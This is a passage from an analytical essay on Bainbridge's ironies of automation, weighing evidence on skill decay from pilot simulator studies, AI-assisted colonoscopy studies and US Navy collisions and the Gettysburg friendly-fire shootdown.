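Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates every task he can and leaves the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over if it fails.

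Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments. An inexperienced one corrects too much and then too little, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like a beginner when he takes the controls. He will also find it hard to tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than normal even though his own has faded.

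Taking over from automation also requires knowledge, and people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and would understand and remember little from classroom teaching alone. The operators of the early 1980s had learned to run their plants by hand before automation. She warned that designers were relying on those skills and could not expect later generations of operators to have them.

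An operator who controls a process by hand keeps a current mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Building that picture takes time, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. Someone who takes over from a machine in a hurry has to act without it.

Experiments going back to 1950 found that after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens, even a highly motivated person no longer notices changes reliably. An alarm can signal changes instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

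In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

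Bainbridge did not run an experiment to test her argument. The argument's strength depends on how quickly skills fade without use and on whether watching a machine helps preserve them. Researchers have measured how quickly skills fade much more often than the effect of watching a machine on skills.

### Four ways to fail at taking over

An operator who takes over badly from a machine has not necessarily lost a skill, because at least four different failures can look the same to someone who sees only the result.

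| What went wrong | Evidence that would establish it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never learned the skill | Weak training and no sign of earlier competence | Teaching |
| The operator learned the skill and lost it | Good performance earlier, worse performance after little practice | Regular practice |
| The operator distrusted the automation and left it off | A working function that was switched off | Reliable equipment and practice in using it |
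| The operator misread which mode the machine was in | A difference between the machine's actual state and what the operator believed | Clearer displays, simpler modes, practice in changing them |

Bainbridge argued that when work is automated, the generation that learned it by hand loses the skill and the next one never acquires it. An investigator cannot tell from a single test whether a person lost the skill or never had it. That requires an earlier score, or at least good evidence of what the person once learned.

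The usual terms for trusting machines too much or too little come from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too heavily, and disuse as neglecting automation that would help. Misuse can lead people to stop checking the automation. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, workload and risk all influence whether operators use automation, but individuals differ so much that their choices are hard to predict.

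Bainbridge knew of an extreme case of disuse at an automated plant, where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought such operators had reasons besides stubbornness, since skill gave them status and the confidence that they could take over if they had to. Distrusting a machine and leaving it off may also be justified if it fails often or if checking its advice takes longer than doing the job.

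Disuse of automation and skill decay are almost opposites. People who leave an automatic function off do its work by hand all day, so lack of practice is a poor explanation if they do it badly. They may have learned a bad method, or the manual task may be too much for anyone to keep up with.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is the best-known maritime case of misuse of automation. On 10 June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles off course. The NTSB found that the antenna cable of the satellite navigation receiver had come loose soon after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed and does not account for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates while the ship drifted off its track for more than a day.

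The officers trusted a position system that had failed, and they misread its mode. The receiver's display marked the change with small abbreviations, but nobody on watch acted on them. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, and this one did not. The officers could have checked their position in other ways, including by radar, with only ordinary competence. Years of accurate satellite positions may have worn down their habit of checking, which would be a kind of decay. But accident investigators cannot establish that without knowing how often the same officers checked before they had the system.

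### How quickly unused skills fade

The largest body of evidence concerns people who learn a task and then do not do it at all. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, searched about 3,600 citations and combined the results of some 50 articles. After they removed 11 extreme results, they had 178 independent ones, covering 8,719 people. In the typical study, researchers trained a group, tested it, left it without practice for a while and tested it again. Arthur and colleagues expressed each loss as a standardized difference:

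d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation of the scores.

On average, scores after a break were 0.95 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person after a break did about as well as someone at the 17th percentile of the same group at the end of training. The loss was large, but it did not grow steadily with time.

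| Time without practice | Results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and only three from breaks of more than a year. The rows also mix different tasks, so the second and fifth rows don't show the same skill after a week and after two months. Arthur and colleagues found a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the break and the change in score, but they calculated it from these eight averages.

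The kind of task made a clearer difference. Performance fell by 0.75 of a standard deviation on physical tasks and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which involve solving problems and making decisions. People lost about three times as much accuracy as speed. They also did much worse when the test conditions differed from those of their training. Only four results covered this comparison, but it is relevant to emergencies, which rarely resemble training.

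Another review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, combined 111 results from training relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the break. The difference between 0.38 and 0.95 suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on which tasks and studies a reviewer includes.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the most recent large review, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, and treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into groups. People who stopped practicing lost half of their accuracy gains from training in about six and a half months, and half of their speed gains in about 13 months. Accuracy fell by 0.08 of a standard deviation each month, so a year without practice would lower it by nearly one standard deviation.

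These reviews give strong evidence that unused skills fade, and can do so within months, but they do not measure skill loss among people who supervise machines. Arthur and colleagues took 88 percent of their results from laboratories and excluded any study in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break. A professional who works with automation has usually practiced for years beforehand, still sees the task being done, and sometimes does it by hand. The rates in the reviews are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a working pilot or ship's officer.

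### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, addressed Bainbridge's question more directly. They started from an experiment published in 1971, in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' hand-eye coordination was still good, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognizing abnormal situations. Modern airline pilots fly constantly, so Casner and colleagues wanted to know what happens when pilots keep flying but machines do much of the work.

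In one study, 16 working pilots of the Boeing 747-400, who averaged 17,844 hours of flying time, flew a full simulator with three levels of automation. At the highest level, an autopilot moved the controls. At the middle level, the pilot steered by following a flight director, a display that indicates which control movement to make, while an autothrottle set the engine power. At the lowest level, the pilot flew from the basic instruments. A copilot carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

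The 16 pilots retained their hand-flying skills well, although only two said they at least sometimes practiced with all the automation switched off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions without the autopilot or flight director, compared with 1 of 48 with full automation. They missed an assigned speed on 7 occasions without these aids and 4 with full automation. Neither difference was statistically significant.

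The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
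|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning a landing | 6 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 |
| Hold the assigned heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Hold the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Keep away from a stall with a false airspeed reading | 15 |

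Only one pilot in Casner and colleagues' study completed the navigation tasks without a recorded error. The pilots still remembered how to operate the radio equipment, but they made errors because they did not consistently check the chart, work out where they were, or decide what had to happen next.

The pilots also noticed that something was wrong during almost every fault, but often failed to follow it up. Five pilots did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault was the hardest because the cockpit had no correct airspeed reading for comparison, and half of the pilots triggered the stall warning four times or more. Pilots who said they had practiced puzzling failures in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

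The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes during the flight whether they were thinking about it. The pilots' thoughts had wandered 20 percent of the time when the flight management computer navigated, compared with 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep their skills if they follow along while the computer works, and may lose them if they don't.

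The study's most interesting idea is that active supervision preserves skill. If that is true, Bainbridge was too pessimistic about watching automation, but the study's evidence is thin. A correlation across 16 people is imprecise. The study also compared pilots with one another and did not assign anyone to supervise more or less closely, so pilots whose attention wanders may make more errors in any cockpit, whether or not automation has weakened their skills.

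No one tested these pilots earlier in their careers or compared them with pilots who had flown without automation. But all 16 remembered considerable training in beacon navigation, and none had practiced it even occasionally, so decay is the most likely explanation for the navigation errors. That explanation is less certain for the instrument faults, because three of the 16 did not recall much training in them. Casner and colleagues also warned that their good result for hand-flying depends on pilots mastering the skill first, and that airlines could undo it by reducing early training.

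After abandoning a landing, pilots who steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on missed an assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for pilots who did everything by hand. Casner and colleagues thought the pilots had probably been overwhelmed at a busy moment. When a similar but weaker pattern appeared during the arrival, they suspected the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of it when the autopilot was off. They had not designed the experiment to separate these explanations, so the results are only a hint that people can misjudge what a partly automated system is doing.

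### Endoscopists with and without AI

Medicine has produced the most direct measurements of people before and after they began working with automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Hospitals can add an AI program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors track quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth.

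Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI program in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the program was on, so the same 19 endoscopists still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the introduction, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the months after it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4 percent). The drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

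Different patients and a much busier schedule could both have lowered the detection rate, so the drop is not proof that AI had weakened the doctors' skills. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

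With AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Yet in 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by an average of eight percentage points. Either the doctors had declined so much that AI could not make up the difference, or something else in the second period made adenomas harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues favored the first explanation, though their study cannot rule out the second. They suggested that earlier trials had overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already affected.

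The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that the doctors lost a skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and were still working without AI on many days. Even novices who completely stop practicing a new skill take months to lose half of what they gained. Attention or effort could drop much faster, and Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused without them. Such a drop would still harm patients, but doctors could recover from it more easily than from losing a skill.

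*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of deskilling only in the Polish study and described that result as an early signal. A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), pointed the other way. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

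| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies used different measures, so only the changes along each row are comparable. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once the doctors lost it, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced group differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for patient mix. The experienced doctors had not benefited from AI, and people who get little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

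The Norwegian study is better designed because Pedersen and colleagues planned it in advance and measured the same doctors three times. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the improvement inexperienced doctors would have made anyway could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. The study makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely but does not rule out a smaller one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a wider review, fairly describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

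### Ships' officers

Few studies have made comparable measurements of ships' officers, including those who supervise the newest, highly automated ships. The US Navy's 2018 simulator test cannot show whether officers' skills had changed, because the Navy had no earlier scores for comparison. To measure the effect of automation, researchers would have to test officers at plotting and navigating by hand before their ship received a new system and again months later, and do the same with officers whose ships had not changed. They would also have to record how well each officer had learned the manual method at the start.

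In the meantime, the pilots are the closest comparison. Steering a ship by hand resembles hand-flying, a skill the pilots retained. Keeping track of a ship's position, working out a plot and noticing that an instrument is wrong resemble the tasks they did badly. If the pattern carries over, an officer who relies on automation would lose the ability to build and check a picture of the traffic before losing the ability to steer. But those pilots had flown thousands of hours and clearly remembered learning to navigate without a computer. An officer who qualified after a few dozen hours on watch may have had much less skill to lose.

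## Whether automation explains the failures on the two ships

The pilots in the simulator had known how to navigate by hand before computers took over the job. Anyone who blames automation for the two collisions has to show that a machine on the destroyers similarly took over a task sailors used to do, that the sailors stopped practicing it as a result, that their skill then faded, and that the faded skill helped cause the collision. If any of these steps is false for a task, the explanation fails for that task. It may still hold for another, because a watch could leave one job to a computer and do the next by hand.

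| Task | Who or what did it | Practice at doing it by hand | Evidence of an earlier, better skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following ships on the Fitzgerald's SPS-67 radar | A sailor pressing a button | Constant | None published |
| Calculating closest points of approach on the Fitzgerald's bridge | ARPA | Apparently little | Officers of the deck had to demonstrate a hand plot to qualify |
| Steering the McCain | A sailor with a wheel | Six times alone | None; the helmsman was new to the Navy |
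| Moving controls between the McCain's stations | Sailors using touch screens | Once or twice, for the helmsman | The executive officer called the crew "kind of rusty" |

### The Fitzgerald's radar and plots

The explanation that automation eroded the crew's skills fails most clearly in the Fitzgerald's combat information center (CIC). The crew had turned off the radar's automatic tracking, so the surface warfare supervisor got far more practice at manual tracking than an operator who used the automatic system. Sailors avoided using the AIS laptop, so it had not eroded their ability to identify ships either.

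Automation is a more plausible explanation for the failures on the Fitzgerald's bridge than for those in its CIC. The officer of the deck relied on ARPA for the ACX Crystal's closest point of approach, and nobody on the bridge seems to have drawn the maneuvering board that the captain's standing orders required. ARPA gives an answer in seconds, while drawing a board takes several minutes, so ARPA may well have reduced practice at hand plotting. In the CIC, watchstanders had no plots because they had not noticed the ships. They said that no ship had come close enough to plot.

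Nobody tested these sailors before and after they came to rely on ARPA, so it is unknown whether their plotting by hand had become worse. A demonstration for a qualification booklet shows that a sailor could once produce a plot, perhaps with a shipmate's help, but not that the sailor was ever quick or accurate enough to use one in traffic.

Better plotting would probably not have prevented the Fitzgerald collision. A hand plot started at the same time would have given the officer of the deck roughly the same answer as the automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA), but later, and she did not act on the answer she had.

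The deskilling explanation could still hold if the lost skill was the habit of checking what a computer displays. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested also noticed that something was wrong and often did not pursue it. But there is no record of how often the OOD had checked her figures in earlier watches. An hour before the collision, with the same ARPA, she had taken the ship safely behind five crossing ships. This is some evidence against a general loss of skill, though it would be stronger if she had not called the captain about them first.

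### The three sailors at the McCain's consoles

According to Miller and colleagues, the McCain's helmsman joined the Navy in February 2017, after the ship had received its touch-screen Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS). He had never learned an older way of steering a destroyer, so he could not have lost that skill. He said he had "no clue what on earth" many of the screen's functions did.

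The boatswain's mate of the watch and the lee helmsman had come from the Antietam, which had no IBNS, and had worked with conventional controls until that year. The boatswain's mate had been a helmsman on the Antietam. Automation had had little time to erode their skills, but they lacked knowledge of the new system. The boatswain's mate told investigators that fellow chief petty officers "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him. The chief responsible for training sailors to use the IBNS had received less than an hour of instruction himself, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

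The best evidence for lost practice is the executive officer's remark that the sailors were "kind of rusty trying to follow those procedures" for transferring thrust. The IBNS let one person steer and set the engines, so crews had less occasion to divide the work between two people, which fits the idea that automation reduces practice. But the helmsman could have had little skill to lose after one or two attempts, and the steps that went wrong involved the new system's menus and sliders.

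The captain had also put the steering into its less automated mode. The NTSB preferred the computer-assisted modes, whereas one would expect it to recommend more hand steering if that skill had decayed. The training standards it proposed would require helmsmen, lee helmsmen and boatswain's mates to demonstrate every function of the system. This advice indicates that the board thought the crew lacked knowledge of the system. It does not prove that they had kept all their older skills, because the board was mainly concerned with restoring a safeguard.

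None of this rules out automation as a contributing cause of the McCain collision. Even people with excellent manual skills can misread which station has control, and the IBNS made that mistake possible and hard to notice.

### Commanders, designers and the Navy ashore

Navy leaders mainly blamed the people aboard. Admiral John Richardson, Chief of Naval Operations at the time, told Miller and colleagues after he retired that the collisions were "avoidable tragedies" and that commanders "own" the outcome of their decisions. Much of the record supports him, since people on both ships could have acted differently without better technology. The Fitzgerald's OOD disobeyed an order that she understood, while the junior officer of the deck saw the danger from the same bridge with the same equipment. The McCain's captain turned down advice to bring in his more experienced team earlier.

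This explanation is weaker on why so many people failed at once. A few careless individuals cannot account for serious accidents on four ships in 2017, or for the Navy's later simulator test, which suggested that a substantial minority of its new officers of the deck had serious weaknesses. Navy leaders also had an interest in how far up the blame went. Miller and colleagues report that the Navy disciplined several admirals who led the Seventh Fleet but nobody in the most senior leadership, and that Richardson had allowed ships to sail without enough time for training or repairs.

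Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. A captain can be fully answerable for a collision without being its main cause. The Navy needs captains to be answerable because every ship must have someone in charge who cannot pass the duty on. But this accountability is a poor guide to preventing the next accident, because a replacement captain would inherit the same radar, training and tired crew.

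The NTSB and several journalists looked for causes beyond the bridge. The U.S. Naval Institute's blog welcomed the NTSB's focus on the Navy's oversight of the McCain. In *Fight the Ship*, Miller, Rose and Faturechi (2019) described the Fitzgerald's sailors as "young, tired and poorly trained" and wrote that officials had ignored warnings for years.

One former senior officer told Miller and colleagues that the IBNS "has no place on the bridge of a U.S. destroyer." Yet they acknowledge that the system operated for years without a major incident, so its design alone cannot have been enough to cause a collision. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Navy's system for tracking problems with major ship equipment contained no report that mentioned the IBNS until after the McCain collision, although the Navy had known since 2014 that the IBNS could malfunction when it followed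 too many ships.

The Fitzgerald did not have an IBNS, so the system's design can explain only the McCain collision. Poor oversight can explain both, because the two ships answered to the same commands and had the same shortages of training time and rest. But other destroyers in the same situation did not collide. Oversight explains why an accident was more likely on both ships, but the timing also depended on the Fitzgerald's turn to 200 degrees and the McCain's thrust transfer in the strait.

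Researchers who study how people work with machines often consider both the person and the equipment when explaining failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, examines automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates over other evidence. It attributes the bias to a combination of the user's knowledge and confidence, the technical design, and the organization around them. The study uses Tesla cars to illustrate the user's part and does not analyze the destroyers, but its approach suits the McCain.

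The McCain collision probably would not have happened if steering transfers had required two people in every mode, if the helmsman had known what the red button did, or if the controls had been divided earlier. Which omission to call the real cause depends on the purpose of the inquiry, since a court-martial has to decide what the captain should have done and an engineer has to decide which control to change.

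This approach is weak because it can be made to fit any accident, since every accident involves people, equipment and an organization. It becomes more useful when one asks which remedy would have helped in both collisions. A redesigned IBNS would not have helped the Fitzgerald. Crews who knew their own equipment well from practice would have had a better chance on both ships, as would watch teams used to questioning each other.

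### The Gettysburg's screens

If heavy reliance on computers were the main danger, that danger should be easier to see on a ship with more of them, such as the cruiser USS Gettysburg. On 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had spent hours defending itself against missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthis.

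The cruiser Gettysburg used Aegis, a system that combines radar and other data and helps the crew choose and engage targets. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the ship's version as one of the most modern in service. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025 with much of the text blacked out. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention technology and lists the contributing causes as too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group.

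According to passages of the report quoted in the press, equipment played a larger part. The crew had several ways to tell a returning jet from a missile, but nearly all of them were in poor condition that night.

| Source of information | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically | Malfunctioning, without the watch's knowledge |
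| Link 16, a radio network on which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions | Down for about three hours that evening; a fault in its reports of friendly positions |
| The cruiser's SPY-1 air search radar | Coverage reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the crew fired |
| The radar plane overhead | Its radar was also faulty |
| The plan for the night's flights | Poorly understood in the CIC |

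In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report, Shukla (2026) counts an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the log for the week before. Five more occurred in the last five hours, each followed by a reset, which is about twice the week's average rate if the log and the later count measure the same thing. The crew did not report these five failures to the strike group, whose standing orders called for every ship's IFF to be fully working.

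The watch in the CIC was changing over as the jets came back to land. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system tagged the two jets as "unknown". The team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Shukla's timeline, the cruiser detected the jets at 23:23 Greenwich time, fired the first missile a minute later, and fired the second about 40 seconds after that. The first jet was slowing to land and had already checked in with the carrier's controllers.

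Air Force Times quotes the investigation as describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. AP (2025) reports that the investigators largely faulted the CIC's sailors as poorly trained and too reliant on technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) similarly mentions too much trust in the accuracy of the ship's information, and a failure at several levels to notice warning signs or voice concerns.

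The mistake is easier to see with a little probability. How strongly a missing IFF reply points to a missile depends on the ratio

P(no reply, if it is a missile) / P(no reply, if it is a friendly jet).

A missile never replies to IFF. Suppose, for illustration, that a working IFF system misses one friendly jet in 100. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, so it is strong evidence of a missile. If the system has failed, no friendly jet's reply gets through either, so a missing reply is equally likely from both and is not evidence of a missile. A crew that does not know the system has failed will still treat the missing reply as strong evidence.

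The Fitzgerald's CIC made a related error when it assumed that few ships were nearby because its plot showed few contacts. That would have been reasonable with a well-tuned radar, but the SPS-67 was not well tuned that night, so a missing echo was much weaker evidence that no ship was there. On both ships, the team treated missing data as if it showed what was outside.

However, "over-reliance" doesn't quite describe a crew that knew its equipment was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report's finding that several watchstanders described frequent IFF problems. They trusted the system at one moment despite its record. The frequent resets may have led them to expect that a fault would soon clear, and because the watch had changed, the new team had not seen the latest one. Some failures were also hard to spot, a problem Bainbridge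 had warned about. The report mentions "stale" IFF data, which suggests that old replies could stay on the display.

On the McCain, repeated false alarms had the opposite effect, leading the crew to believe that steering had failed when it had not. On both ships, the equipment had failed or given false warnings so often that its past behavior was a poor guide to whether it was working. Sailors needed to find out, and neither crew did so in time.

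### How far the comparison holds

The four-step test gives a different result for the Gettysburg than for the destroyers. On the Gettysburg, computers had taken over much of the work of identifying aircraft. The crew also lacked practice at working with the carrier's pilots, mainly because the ships had been apart. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) cites the report's figure that the cruiser had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. Skill decay is still unproven, because no published part of the report compares the crew's performance with an earlier, better one.

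The Gettysburg investigators described misuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense of relying on automation too heavily. The Fitzgerald's CIC had the reverse problem, because sailors did not use auto-tracking or the AIS laptop. The Gettysburg case is therefore a poor model for what happened at the Fitzgerald's radar consoles, though it resembles the OOD's reliance on an ARPA figure that was out of date after her ship turned.

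Teamwork on the cruiser and the Fitzgerald was much more alike. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not speak up as the Navy had trained them to. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the night's strikes, and Shukla reports that they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The Fitzgerald's watch had no briefing for its passage south. After the first missile hit, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

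The two cases also differ greatly. The Gettysburg's captain had a minute or two to decide, under fire, and could have lost his ship by waiting if the targets had been missiles. The Fitzgerald's OOD had 22 minutes and no enemy. Turning or slowing early is usually the safe way to avoid a collision, but holding fire to be safe may be a mistake. The investigators took this into account and still judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

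The cruiser's equipment was also more at fault than the NTSB found the equipment on either destroyer to be. A Navy official told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis defects. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with that spending or with the IFF fault described in the same article. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the strike group was carrying.

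An earlier case supports the idea that trusting a machine's classification can be fatal. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to Shukla, the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. British investigators thought a deliberate pause might have let the crew or the system correct the error. They also criticized the battery's training and its lack of communications equipment, which would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who said of the Army's simulated battles that "all it trains you to do is just react."

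That complaint is quite different from the usual worry about deskilling. The platoon leader thought soldiers had practiced plenty, but had learned to respond to the system quickly instead of questioning it. A crew trained that way could perform well in every drill and be no better at recognizing a false target.

The Truman's collision with the merchant ship Besiktas-M, on the same deployment as the Gettysburg's mistake, is a closer match to the 2017 collisions. It happened on 12 February 2025 near Port Said, at the Mediterranean end of the Suez Canal. The carrier was behind schedule and making 19 knots in crowded water. AP reports that at that speed it needed almost a mile and a half to stop after halting its engines. The investigators found that the leading cause was the officer in charge not doing enough to get clear. They also found that fatigue and a "just get it done" culture contributed,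 and The Aviationist quotes their finding that the captain had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation to subordinates.

Breaking Defense reports that investigators compared the Truman's collision directly with those of the Fitzgerald and McCain, and blamed poor bridge resource management. Press accounts of the report mention no failed sensor and no misplaced trust in a computer. A senior Navy official said that the service had learned from 2017, but also that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. Nobody was seriously injured in the Truman's collision, although eight sailors were in a space less than ten feet from the point of impact and 120 were asleep a hundred feet farther forward.
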